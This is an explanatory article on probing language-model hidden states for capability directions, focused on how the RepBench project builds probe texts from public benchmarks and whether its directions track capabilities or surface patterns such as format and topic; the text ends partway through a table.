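# Building probe datasets from public benchmarks to find capability directions in language models, and telling capabilities from surface patterns

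## Hidden states, probes and benchmarks

Probing is a technique for studying what information a neural network carries in its internal computations. A researcher feeds texts to a language model, records the numbers it computes on the way to its output, and fits a simple classifier, the probe, to those numbers. If the probe can tell favourable film reviews from hostile ones from these numbers alone, the model's internal state varies with sentiment, and the probe usually gives a direction along which it varies. Researchers have published such directions for sentiment, truthfulness and political leaning. More recently, they have looked for directions that correspond to capabilities, such as mathematical reasoning or summarization.

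What a probe detects depends on the texts used to build it, and most researchers have created these texts for their own studies. *RepBench* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) instead takes them from public benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and uses the papers behind the benchmarks to label what each text measures. The project comes from the e-commerce company Shopee and has two versions, which differ in their texts, numbers and claims. Its main difficulty is that every benchmark also has its own surface patterns, so a direction labeled "mathematical reasoning" may correspond to reasoning or to the dollar signs around the formulas.

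### Hidden states and layers

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of a thousand numbers or more. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token out of the vectors from the layer below, and in doing so mixes in information from earlier tokens. A last step turns the top vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the model draws its next token according to those scores. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, write this for a text $X$ as

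$$A_1(X)=E(X),\qquad A_\ell(X)=B_\ell\big(A_{\ell-1}(X)\big),\qquad f(X)=R\big(A_L(X)\big),$$

where $E$ makes the first vectors, $B_\ell$ is the layer numbered $\ell$, and $R$ produces the scores for the next token. $A_\ell(X)$ is a table with one row per token. Each row is the hidden state of that token at layer $\ell$; other writers call it an activation, a representation or an embedding.

Anyone who fits a probe has to choose a token and a layer. In models of this kind, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole text. Beaglehole and colleagues use the last token, as does RepBench. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods for detecting and steering concepts, scores every token and keeps the highest score. Probes for sentiment tend to work best in the middle layers and less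 well towards the final ones. RepBench's later version records hidden states at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each model's depth.

### Why researchers look for directions

The reason is the linear representation hypothesis. Its early evidence came from vectors for single words: in 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" comes out close to "man" minus "woman", as though one fixed vector led from male to female. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the present use of the term to Elhage and colleagues, who proposed in 2022 that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formula, in which a hidden state is the sum of one vector for each concept present:

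$$h=\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i .$$

If hidden states were built this way, and the concept vectors did not overlap too much, one could measure a concept by projecting $h$ onto its vector and insert the concept by adding the vector to $h$.

Some linear structure is to be expected, because much of a network's arithmetic consists of multiplying by matrices and adding constants, which disturbs directions very little, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. But the same paper judges the strong form of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, "almost certainly false" for these models. Days of the week, for instance, lie on a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute and therefore not very informative, and Lee and colleagues want any such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. As an example of why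 this matters, they cite Nanda and colleagues, who probed a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. A linear probe for black against white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they changed the label to "my stone" against "your stone". *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) also warns that a linear probe may separate the classes of a concept even where no consistent direction leads from one class to another.

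### Readouts

A readout is a rule that turns a hidden state into a score. Fitting one requires positive texts, which have the label, and negative texts, which do not. Most readouts in this field compute the dot product of the hidden state $h(x)$ with a direction $w$, so $s(x)=w\cdot h(x)$, and differ in how researchers find $w$.

The usual measure of success is the AUC (also written AUROC). It is the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative text in which the positive text scores higher, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying $w$ by a positive number does not change the AUC.

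DiffMean is the simplest way to get a direction. It subtracts the average hidden state of the negatives from that of the positives:

$$w_{\text{DiffMean}}=\frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+}h\;-\;\frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-}h .$$

There is nothing to optimise. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give the condition under which it works as intended: the hidden states must shift with the concept along a fixed direction, and other factors must be under control. The sum formula above shows what happens otherwise. If $p_i^+$ is the share of positive texts that contain concept $i$ and $p_i^-$ the share of negative texts, then averaging gives

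$$w_{\text{DiffMean}}=\sum_i (p_i^+-p_i^-)\,c_i .$$

Any feature that is more common among the positives than the negatives contributes to the direction in proportion to the difference in frequency. If all the positives and none of the negatives contain typeset formulas, the direction includes the vector for typeset formulas at full weight, along with the vector for reasoning.

Logistic regression fits the direction to the labels. It models the probability of a positive as $1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ and, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

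$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot h_i+b)}\big).$$

The first term keeps the weights small. The constant $C$ sets how much the fit to the training texts counts relative to this term, and RepBench's later version uses $C=0.1$. Fel and colleagues note that a probe of this sort may not find the direction along which the concept varies, because another direction detects the concept more accurately.

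Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the hidden states vary most, without using the labels. RepBench's later version computes the top ten components from all the training texts together, then uses the labels to choose the component with the best training AUC and to decide which end counts as positive. Wu and colleagues also call their method PCA, but they take the first component of the positive texts alone. PCA scores from the two works are therefore not comparable, even on the same texts.

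A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild hidden states out of a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The activity of feature $j$ is

$$a_j=\sigma(w_j\cdot h+b_j),$$

where $\sigma$ sets values below a threshold to zero. RepBench's later version searches a public dictionary of about 16,000 features for the single one with the best AUC on the training texts. Wu and colleagues make the same kind of selection in one of their two SAE variants. A poor score for the best single feature leaves open how well several features would do together.

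J-Lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, gives each vocabulary entry its own direction at layer $\ell$. As *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes, it multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$, the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the final hidden states of that token and later ones. It then applies the model's unembedding matrix, which turns a final hidden state into one score per vocabulary entry. The older logit lens applies the unembedding matrix directly, which *U-Space* (2026) explains is equivalent to treating the layers after $\ell$ as if they did nothing. RepBench turns J-Lens into a detector. For each target (the capability or other property in the label), it uses the training texts to choose, from a short list, the word whose score best separates positives from negatives.

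### A worked example

Suppose hidden states had two numbers instead of thousands. Three positive texts have the hidden states (5, 1), (3, 2) and (1, 3), and three negative texts have (2, 2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The positives average (3, 2) and the negatives (1, 1), so the DiffMean direction is (2, 1). A text's score is twice its first number plus its second.

| Text | Hidden state | DiffMean, (2, 1) | Best principal component, (1, 0) | A separating direction, (1, 2) |
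|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive 1 | (5, 1) | 11 | 5 | 7 |
| Positive 2 | (3, 2) | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Positive 3 | (1, 3) | 5 | 1 | 7 |
| Negative 1 | (2, 2) | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Negative 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative 3 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| AUC | | 0.89 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

There are nine positive-negative pairs. Under DiffMean, the first two positives score higher than all three negatives, and the third positive, at 5, scores below only the negative at 6. DiffMean therefore ranks eight of the nine pairs correctly, or 0.89.

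The six points vary independently along the two axes, so the principal components are the axes themselves. The first has the higher AUC, ranking 7.5 of the nine pairs correctly (a tie at 1 counts as half).

The last column shows that a perfect direction exists, and a logistic regression with a weak enough penalty would find one like it. This is weak evidence that the direction would work on new texts, because the same six points were used to find it and to test it. When each hidden state has more numbers than there are texts, some direction will separate almost any two groups, even groups assigned by coin toss. Researchers therefore fit a probe on some texts and report its AUC on others, and the choice of test texts matters a great deal.

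The calculation doesn't use what the positives have in common, so the six scores would be the same whether the label were "requires algebra" or "ends in a question mark".

### What a benchmark supplies

A benchmark consists of items, a reference answer or scoring rule for each, and a statement by its creators of what a good score measures. In one item from MATH, a collection of competition problems, five workers can paint four houses in a given time, and the task is to find how many workers could paint twelve houses in half that time. The answer is 30. In one item from BBQ, a test of social bias, a 62-year-old and a 28-year-old meet for drinks and complain about their day, and the question is which of them works in tech. The text doesn't include that information, so a model that names the younger one has relied on a stereotype.

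RepBench uses the painting problem as a positive probe text for formal mathematical reasoning and the BBQ item as a negative one. Both labels come from the benchmarks and don't depend on whether the model under study would answer either question correctly.

### Purpose-made texts and the case against them

Before RepBench, researchers usually supplied the texts themselves. In 2023, Zou and colleagues named the field representation engineering and derived directions from sets of stimulus texts. That same year, Turner and colleagues derived directions from contrasting prompts and added them to a model's hidden states to change its output. Panickssery and colleagues later also used this method, called steering.

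Some researchers fill in templates, which are sentences with a slot for a name or a number. Others write contrast pairs by hand, each made of two texts that differ only in the property of interest. These pairs suit DiffMean, which requires everything else to be held fixed. But they take work to write, and it is not obvious what to pair with a text that calls for summarization.

A third method is to have a language model write the texts, as Wu and colleagues did for their comparison, AxBench. Starting from a description of a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, GPT-4o-mini picks a genre for it (text, code or mathematics) and writes the positives by answering instructions from that genre in a way that brings in the concept. For the negatives, the model under study answers instructions from all three genres without a concept to bring in, and the same negatives are used for every concept.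 Each concept gets 144 training texts, which cost less than a hundredth of a cent each.

The positive and negative training texts therefore differ in their authors and mix of genres as well as in the concept, and a probe could respond to any of these differences. Wu and colleagues partly guard against this by including harder negatives in their test data. GPT-4o-mini wrote these texts, which use a related word in another sense.

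Li and colleagues object to purpose-made data for two reasons. First, when researchers use different texts in every paper, readers cannot tell whether one method is better than another or was only tested on easier examples. Second, a direction found using a single dataset can reflect that dataset's format and wording, so an apparent measure of a capability is partly a measure of style.

The complaint about comparison is sound, but any shared corpus would address it, and AxBench already runs many methods on one synthetic corpus. The complaint about format is more serious, and it also applies to benchmarks. Many benchmarks present all their items in one layout, often on one topic and in one language, and a probe trained on only one such benchmark cannot distinguish the capability from these surface features. Li and colleagues therefore require more than one benchmark for every target, hoping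 that the formats will differ while the capability stays the same.

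## What it means to call a direction a capability

Li and colleagues label the painting problem "formal mathematical reasoning" because it comes from MATH, and the direction fitted on such texts gets the same name. A high score along that direction could mean that the text is about numbers and quantities (its topic), that the model has classified it as a word problem of the sort found in school tests (the task type), that solving it takes mathematical reasoning (its demand on a solver), or that the model is about to solve it (success).

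For a strong model these mostly coincide, but they differ when a model is too weak for the problem. Suppose such a model answers 15 because it triples the number of workers for three times as many houses but doesn't adjust for having only half the time. The text is still about quantities, and the model has very likely recognised a word problem. It may also have recognised that the problem requires reasoning about rates. The score should be low only if the direction tracks success.

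A high score would therefore be evidence that the direction does not track success, but it would not show whether the direction tracks topic, task type or demand. Distinguishing those three requires other texts, such as the invented ones below.

| Text | If the direction tracks topic | Task type | Demand | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting problem, weak model | high | high | high | low |
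| Painting problem, strong model | high | high | high | high |
| A table of house-painting rates, with no question | high | low | low | nothing to solve |
| "Five workers paint four houses in six days. How many workers are there?", weak model | high | high | low | high |
| A long message about a wedding, in which the caterer needs the same calculation to decide how many cooks to hire, weak model | low | low | high | low |

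The word "capability" suggests success, or at least demand. A model can detect topic and task type without being able to solve anything.

### From benchmark to direction

Anyone who concludes that a direction represents mathematical reasoning because its texts come from a mathematics benchmark relies on five premises:

1. The benchmark measures mathematical reasoning.
2. Its items need mathematical reasoning.
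3. The model uses mathematical reasoning on them.
4. The hidden state at the last token of the prompt reflects that use.
5. The contrast between positive and negative texts isolates mathematical reasoning from everything else that differs between them.

If one of these is false, the direction may still separate the two groups of texts very well, but for some other reason.

### Whether benchmarks measure what their papers claim

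Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, by keyword. This left 2,189 articles, which GPT-4o mini narrowed to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 and answered 21 questions about each.

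The review divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The premise fails when the task and metric don't measure the phenomenon well, or when the phenomenon has no agreed definition.

Most of the reviewed benchmark articles (78.2%) define the phenomenon they aim to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the phenomenon has many possible definitions or no clear one. In 61.2% of cases, the phenomenon combines several abilities. Only 53.4% of the articles present evidence that their benchmark is valid, and 16.0% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

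These figures depend on the reviewers' judgment. When two people reviewed a random sample of 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. A benchmark can also measure its phenomenon well even if its paper never argues that it does. For RepBench, the figures on definitions matter most, because Li and colleagues take their labels from what benchmark papers say they measure. If a phenomenon is a composite, one direction has to represent several abilities. Two benchmarks with the same label may also measure different things when the phenomenon's definition is contested.

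### Whether the items need the ability

To check RepBench's labels, reviewers ask whether success on a task requires the named target, regardless of how hard the task is or how well models do on it. Even so, Li and colleagues file mathematics problems under several targets besides formal mathematical reasoning. One GSM8K problem asks how much change Theo gets from $10 after buying a pen and some paper, and its target is "uncertainty metacognition", roughly a model's awareness of how sure it is. A problem about pounds of lobster in three harbors is filed under "pedagogical adaptation and student state tracking".

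Nobody needs to assess their own confidence to work out that Theo's change is $3. GSM8K can serve as a test of confidence if a researcher also asks the model how sure it is, but the probe text doesn't include that question. The label then describes a demand that comes from how the researcher used the benchmark, and a hidden state recorded on the problem alone has no obvious connection with that demand.

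Items that do require the named ability may require others just as much. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to measure this by selectively damaging a model. They chose ten abilities based on a theory of human intelligence and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. As a check, ten volunteers matched a sample of the questions to abilities and picked the intended one in 92.2% of cases.

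The next step is to find the weights that matter for each ability. For a weight $\theta_j$ and a loss $L$ on that ability's questions, the importance score is

$$I(\theta_j)\approx\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_j}\,\theta_j\right| ,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Kim and colleagues then set the top 1.024% of weights to zero, counting only those in the model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately). They ran the damaged model on ten benchmarks and computed an Ability Impact Score,

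$$\text{AIS}=\frac{P-P_{\text{ablated}}}{P-P_{\text{chance}}},$$

where $P$ is the intact model's performance, $P_{\text{ablated}}$ the damaged model's, and $P_{\text{chance}}$ what guessing would achieve. A score of 0 means that the damage made no difference, and a score of 1 means that it wiped out everything above guessing.

For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the ability in a benchmark's name is often not the one with the largest effect:

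| Benchmark | Largest effect | Ability its name or subject suggests |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.060 |
| LogiQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning, temporal reasoning, 0.033 each | Deductive reasoning, 0.019 |
| CommonsenseQA | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 | Commonsense and causal reasoning, 0.026 |

In CommonsenseQA, commonsense and causal reasoning ties for the lowest score among the ten abilities. The two code-generation benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, depend on nearly all the abilities. The highest score in the study is 0.33, for semantic relationships on HumanEval. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. On a given benchmark, the similarity between any two models' profiles ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 and averaged 0.64, where 1 means identical.

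The exact scores should be read with caution, because for two abilities they don't match the accuracies that Kim and colleagues also report. Without the weights for quantitative reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K falls from 0.773 to 0.742. By their formula, that gives a score of 0.040, but their main results list 0.060. For contextual recall, the same calculation gives 0.049 instead of 0.072. The order of the two abilities is unchanged, but many of the differences between abilities are no larger than these discrepancies.

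Removing a fixed share of weights can also misrank the abilities a benchmark needs. If quantitative reasoning depends on weights spread widely through the model, and factual knowledge on a concentrated few, the removal will do less harm to quantitative reasoning even when the benchmark needs it more. The scores are therefore better evidence that benchmarks draw on many abilities at once than of which ability matters most. This still weakens the premise, because a direction fitted on GSM8K texts could correspond to keeping track of who owns what as easily as to arithmetic.

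### What the model does, and when

A model may answer a problem without the reasoning a person might need. It may have seen the problem and its solution during training, or it may choose among answer options by their wording. Other researchers have looked for a direction that separates reasoning from memorization, which RepBench's labels don't distinguish. A weak model may also do nothing that counts as using the ability. On the painting problem, it might multiply two of the numbers and stop.

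Results on LogiQA hint that models can use unhelpful methods on a task. Llama's accuracy rose slightly when Kim and colleagues removed the weights for long-term knowledge, quantitative reasoning or semantic relationships. They suggest that outside facts and numerical rules of thumb had led the model towards plausible wrong options. But the impact scores are only between −0.003 and −0.010, so the gains could be due to chance.

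Even if the model does reason, the hidden state may be recorded too early to show it. RepBench records the hidden state before the model has written anything. Current models usually work through a word problem in the text they write, so most of the reasoning has not happened yet. At that point, the hidden state can reflect the model's reading of the problem and perhaps some preparation for the answer.

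Some target capabilities cannot be seen in a single prompt. In RepBench's first version, "prompt and context robustness" is one of four targets with an AUC below 0.65 on all twelve models. Li and colleagues point out that this target concerns what happens when the input changes, which is not visible in one prompt.

The remaining premise concerns the contrast between the painting problem and the BBQ item. They differ in topic, task type, demand, format and vocabulary, so a direction could track any of these differences and score equally well. A better negative would be the question "How many workers are there?" from the table above, which keeps the painters and the word-problem form but removes almost all the mathematics. Li and colleagues list matched hard negatives of this kind among the improvements still to be made.

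### Small and large models

If directions tracked success, their scores should be much higher in models that succeed more often. In RepBench's second version, DiffMean's mean AUC on benchmarks left out of the fitting is 0.805 for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.833 for Qwen3-32B. In the first version, which uses a different corpus, the same models score 0.775 and 0.794. Li and colleagues don't report how well the models do on the benchmarks. But a gap of 0.02 or 0.03 is small, given that the larger model has more than fifty times as many parameters and can solve many problems the smaller one can't.

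Extra training in reasoning doesn't raise the score either. RepBench includes a copy of Qwen3-8B trained further on reasoning written out by DeepSeek's R1 model. In the second version, this copy's mean DiffMean AUC is 0.777, compared with 0.821 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. That difference is larger than the one between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. With J-Lens, the readout based on vocabulary words, scores even appear to fall as models get larger, from 0.688 for Qwen3-0.6B to 0.610 for Qwen3-32B in the first version.

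The same targets also tend to be easy or hard to read across models. Li and colleagues ranked the 94 targets of the first version by DiffMean AUC for each model and compared the rankings. Correlations between pairs of models range from 0.62 to 0.92, with a median of 0.82. They conclude that readability is "a property of the data as much as of the model".

RepBench's labels probably track the type of text more than the model's competence, and small models probably recognise types of text nearly as well as large ones. RepBench does not test this directly; it is an inference from the fact that the probe is fitted without information about which problems a model gets right.

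However, a weak model may represent a demand that it cannot meet, much as a student can see that a problem calls for calculus without knowing any. Li and colleagues cite Yan and colleagues (2024), who found that "cognition" becomes linearly readable in a model earlier in training than the corresponding ability to express it. If this holds for RepBench's targets, a direction that tracks demand would also score about the same in small and large models.

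The reply makes demand a possible explanation for the small gap, but topic or task type would explain it equally well. Accepting the reply means giving up the claim that the direction indicates whether the model will succeed. The averages could also hide larger gaps on a few difficult targets.

Size does affect hidden states in other ways. *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (Xu) tests whether the distances between hidden states line up with the directions that the unembedding matrix uses to score the next token. It covers seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three models from other families. In the intermediate layers, the distances line up with these directions more than with random subspaces of the same size, but how strongly depends on the size of the model. So a nearly constant AUC may only mean that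 benchmark texts are easy enough to tell apart in both small and large models, and doesn't show that the models have the same internal structure.

### Labels from prompts and labels from outcomes

RepBench's labels are prompt labels, which describe only the text, whereas an outcome label describes what a particular model did with it. A researcher gets outcome labels by running the model on each item and grading its answers, then contrasts the hidden states from solved items with those from unsolved ones.

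An example from Benchmark Profiling shows the difference. In a GSM8K problem, Charisma works eight hours a day and walks for five minutes of each hour, and the question is how many minutes she walks in five days. The intact Llama model correctly answers 200. With some of its MLP weights set to zero, the model writes equally fluent steps but answers 12,000. The two runs have the same prompt label but opposite outcome labels.

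Outcome labels come closer to measuring success, and Li and colleagues list probes based on them as future work. But a model that solves none of the problems produces no positive texts, so the method can't be used in the case of the weak model and the painting problem. Solved items also tend to be easier, and often shorter, so a direction could track difficulty or length rather than success.

Guessing adds errors to the labels. If a model can reliably answer 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get another 15% right by luck, and more than a quarter of the texts labelled as successes will be lucky guesses. Wrong answers can also mislead, because the hidden state may contain information the model didn't use. *Learning More from Less*, which is about testing models on fewer items, calls right-or-wrong labels "a lossy view of the model's decision process".

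For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid some of this by fitting two probes. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) uses a knowledge probe for what the model knows and a prediction probe for what it answers. Each probe has one vector of weights $w_i$ for each of the $k$ options. Adding the same vector to all of them raises every option's score equally and leaves the choice unchanged, so the comparison first subtracts their average:

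$$\tilde w_i=w_i-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j .$$

The vectors $\tilde w_i$ of each probe span a subspace, as two directions span a plane. The angles between the two probes' subspaces show how far apart the probes are. A second measure, CKA, shows whether the probes separate the same examples in the same way. If knowledge and prediction lie in different subspaces, then "the model has the capability" and "the model will answer correctly" correspond to different directions.

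### Fifty models on three benchmarks

In *Same Benchmark, Same Subspace*, Kim and Lee (2026) asked whether correct answers on different benchmarks have anything in common. For each model and benchmark, they found the subspace of the hidden states in which a linear probe best identifies correct answers. They studied 50 models from six architecture families, including models fine-tuned in several ways and some made by merging other models. The benchmarks were MMLU (many school and university subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), and AGIEval (questions drawn from exams written for people).

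Kim and Lee compared the subspaces using the Gram cosine, which doesn't depend on the coordinates of a model's hidden states and so allows comparisons between unrelated models. On the same benchmark, the subspaces of different models were strongly aligned, with a Gram cosine of up to 0.87, compared with about 0.001 for random subspaces. Across benchmarks, the subspaces were nearly orthogonal. Kim and Lee conclude that the benchmark, rather than the model, determines this geometry.

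This is a problem for anyone who wants to find an "answers correctly" direction on one benchmark and use it elsewhere. It also resembles the RepBench result that the same targets are easy for different models, although RepBench's labels come from prompts and Kim and Lee's come from correct answers.

It is less clear why the subspaces differ. Kim and Lee found that the subspaces partly overlap for benchmarks that make similar cognitive demands, and are orthogonal for benchmarks that require different kinds of reasoning. The subspaces may reflect those demands, or they may reflect topics, wording and layout, which benchmarks with similar demands often share. The evidence doesn't separate these explanations, partly because three benchmarks give only three pairs to compare.

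Kim and Lee also found that their probes did at least as well as the models' own answers. They take this to mean that a benchmark score depends partly on how efficiently a model turns what it represents into an answer, so a model could fail an item even though its hidden state distinguishes the correct answer. A less generous explanation is that a probe trained on a benchmark's answer key can learn regularities in that key, while the model has to answer without such training. If the probes had learned many such regularities, one would expect near-orthogonality between benchmarks. Before calling a direction from MedQA "medical reasoning", a researcher would need to find it again on a medical benchmark with different authors and a different format.

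## Collecting probe texts from benchmarks and their papers

To check a direction on a second benchmark, a researcher has to decide which benchmarks test the same thing. Li and colleagues compiled a list of targets from what benchmark papers claim to measure. They then searched public collections for datasets that fit each target, and used a language model to assign datasets to targets. A benchmark can therefore end up under a target that its own paper never mentions.

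### From papers to a list of targets

For RepBench's first version, Li and colleagues collected 13,427 benchmark papers and extracted the stated measurement targets as 14,896 short phrases, about 1.1 per paper. That is low, given that Bean and colleagues found that most benchmarks test a combination of abilities. A paper about reading medical charts in Spanish, for example, could easily contribute one phrase that covers all the abilities involved. The phrases also record only the stated targets, which may differ from what the benchmarks actually measure.

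Many phrases differ only in wording, and the next step merges these. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, turned each name and its definition into a vector. The similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$ is their cosine,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert},$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Li and colleagues compared each phrase with its 15 nearest neighbours, linked those with a cosine of at least 0.90, and treated every connected group as one concept. This left 9,576 concepts.

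Two phrases can be in the same group because a chain of links connects them, so they may be much less similar than the threshold of 0.90 suggests. A cosine of 0.90 is an angle of about 26 degrees. If A is 26 degrees from B, and B is 26 degrees from C, A and C can be 52 degrees apart, which is a cosine of 0.62. With three links, the cosine can be as low as 0.22. The threshold can also separate synonyms whose cosine is 0.89. And because the grouping uses embeddings of descriptions, two different meanings of "reasoning" may be merged if their papers describe them in similar words.

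Li and colleagues then grouped the concepts with weighted k-means, which places $k$ centres among the vectors and assigns each vector to its nearest centre. It looks for the arrangement that minimises

$$\sum_i m_i\,\lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of concept $i$, $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre it belongs to, and $m_i$ is its weight, presumably the number of times papers mention it. With such weights, popular concepts pull the centres towards themselves, and a rare ability ends up with whichever popular one is nearest.

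Li and colleagues chose the number of centres, 200, in advance, which gives an average of 48 concepts per cluster. More centres would have produced narrower targets. K-means also assigns every concept to a cluster, even those that fit nowhere, and its result depends on the starting positions, so they tried four sets.

A language model then reviewed the clusters. It named and defined each one, flagged concepts that didn't belong, and considered merging clusters whose centres had a cosine similarity of at least 0.80. A final audit checked whether each cluster was a model capability or only an artifact of evaluation, and independent votes decided contested exclusions. This produced 182 categories in 13 families.

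Some of the surviving categories are hard to tell apart by name. The first version has both "temporal reasoning" and "temporal reasoning and forecasting", and both "adversarial robustness" and "deception and adversarial robustness". This matters because a text filed under one category in a pair can serve as a negative example for the other. The first version also has "cross benchmark generalization", which sounds like a property of a set of test results, and no single text could require it. The family labels are loose too. For example, "syntactic structure and grammaticality" belongs to the reasoning family.

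### What plain text can express

RepBench uses only written prompts, so Li and colleagues removed categories that need other inputs. They excluded the families for multimodal grounding, planning and tool use, and meta-evaluation. They also excluded any category in which more than 40% of mentions were multimodal, more than 50% depended on tools, or more than 50% concerned long, multi-step tasks. For categories that combined tool use with long tasks, the thresholds were slightly lower.

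The first version of RepBench kept 94 categories and left out 88. The missing categories include all 31 for multimodal grounding, which need images, video or audio, and all 23 for planning and tool use, which need a record of what an agent saw and did. The other 34 come from elsewhere in the taxonomy. RepBench therefore doesn't cover everything benchmarks measure, and Li and colleagues describe the two missing families as a gap for later work to fill.

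The choice of categories rightly didn't depend on how well probes did on them, since dropping the targets that were hard to read would have raised the average score without improving anything. But the filter applies to categories, and a category can pass with up to 40% multimodal mentions, so several datasets of images or videos got in.

### Matching datasets to targets

For each target, Li and colleagues searched public dataset hubs, asked a language model which candidates fit, and checked every match for meaning. Some matches are still hard to defend. The first version lists ReDial under "dialectal and sociolinguistic robustness", meaning the ability to handle dialects and differences in how social groups speak. *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, which introduced ReDial, describes it as more than 10,000 conversations about movie recommendations. Its Hugging Face page, *redial*,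 is tagged "conversational recommendation" and "sentiment analysis". RepBench's printed example is a casual exchange about scary movies with little punctuation. The informal spelling may have suggested the match, but a probe trained on these texts could simply detect talk about films.

RepBench's first version also lists some well-known benchmarks under unexpected labels. It puts CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, under "faithful explanation and rationale generation", although the printed question doesn't ask for an explanation. It puts an MMLU question about corporate governance under "input robustness". As with GSM8K and confidence, the labels may describe what researchers add to the question, such as a request for a rationale.

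Li and colleagues require at least two independent benchmarks for every target. After the first round of collection for the first version, 21 targets had only one, so they ran a targeted search and added a second source to each, about 3,200 texts in total. In the finished corpus, 39 of the 94 targets have only the required two benchmarks, the median target has three, and the target with the most, "low resource cross lingual transfer", has 21.

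How well the rule works depends on how different the two benchmarks are. For formal mathematical reasoning, Li and colleagues name both MATH and MATH500 as sources. MATH500 is 500 problems selected from MATH, so even if the two count as separate benchmarks, their problems share authors, style and typesetting. Two benchmarks can also be too different. Kim and Lee found that the subspaces for correct answers on different benchmarks were nearly perpendicular, so benchmarks with the same capability label may not share a direction.

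The headline counts for the two versions are not quite like for like:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets, as stated | 353 | 337 |
| Pairs of a dataset and a target | 353 | 358 |
| Probe texts | 46,149 | 44,387 |

In the first version, the benchmark counts for the 94 targets add up to exactly 353. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, and CulturalBench, a test of cultural knowledge, each appear under two targets, so 353 must be the number of pairs of a benchmark and a target, and the number of different datasets is lower. The second version counts 337 different datasets in 358 pairs. The corpus therefore gained five pairs between versions but lost 1,762 texts.

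Sharing datasets also makes some targets resemble each other. "Formal deductive reasoning" and "multi step reasoning trace management" each draw on only two sources, one of which is StrategyQA. Each target has 300 texts in the first version, and the appendix prints the same question about Rosalind Franklin for both. Up to half the texts could be identical, which would partly explain any similarity between the two directions.

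### From a record to a probe text

Datasets on public hubs store each item as a record with named fields. A GSM8K record has a question and an answer, and RepBench's probe text for the problem about Theo's pen is only the question. Other datasets have fields for answer options, supporting passages, identifiers, images or a correct solution, and field names vary between datasets. Writing a separate conversion for each of several hundred datasets would take a long time, so Li and colleagues use heuristic schema mapping, which applies general rules to guess which fields hold the relevant text and then joins those fields.

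The counts suggest a limit of 150 texts per dataset. In the first version, targets with two benchmarks have at most 300 texts, those with three have at most 450, and the pattern continues up to the largest target. Targets have between 129 and 2,844 texts, with a median of 400.

The rules work well when the whole task is in one field, as with GSM8K, but less well with nested fields. For example, the probe text for a science question from the ARC benchmark contains "Options: label: A B C D text:" followed by all four answers in a row. A person could still work out the question, but the field names have become part of the text, and they probably appear in the same place in every record from that dataset.

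Sometimes the rules pick up the answer along with the question, or instead of it. A text from LLMNodeBed, filed under "graph structural reasoning", begins with the answer and an explanation of why a paper belongs to certain subject areas. The example from SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair reported bugs, is a change to a test file. A probe that treats both these texts and GSM8K problems as examples of a capability combines hidden states taken at the end of finished work with hidden states taken at the end of a problem, before any work has started.

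The first version's appendix prints one example record for each target. Several of these records contain no task, and others are missing the part that tested the target.

| Target in the first version | Source benchmark | Contents of the printed record |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific hypothesis and law discovery | NewtonBench-60K | A pointer to one frame of a simulated free fall |
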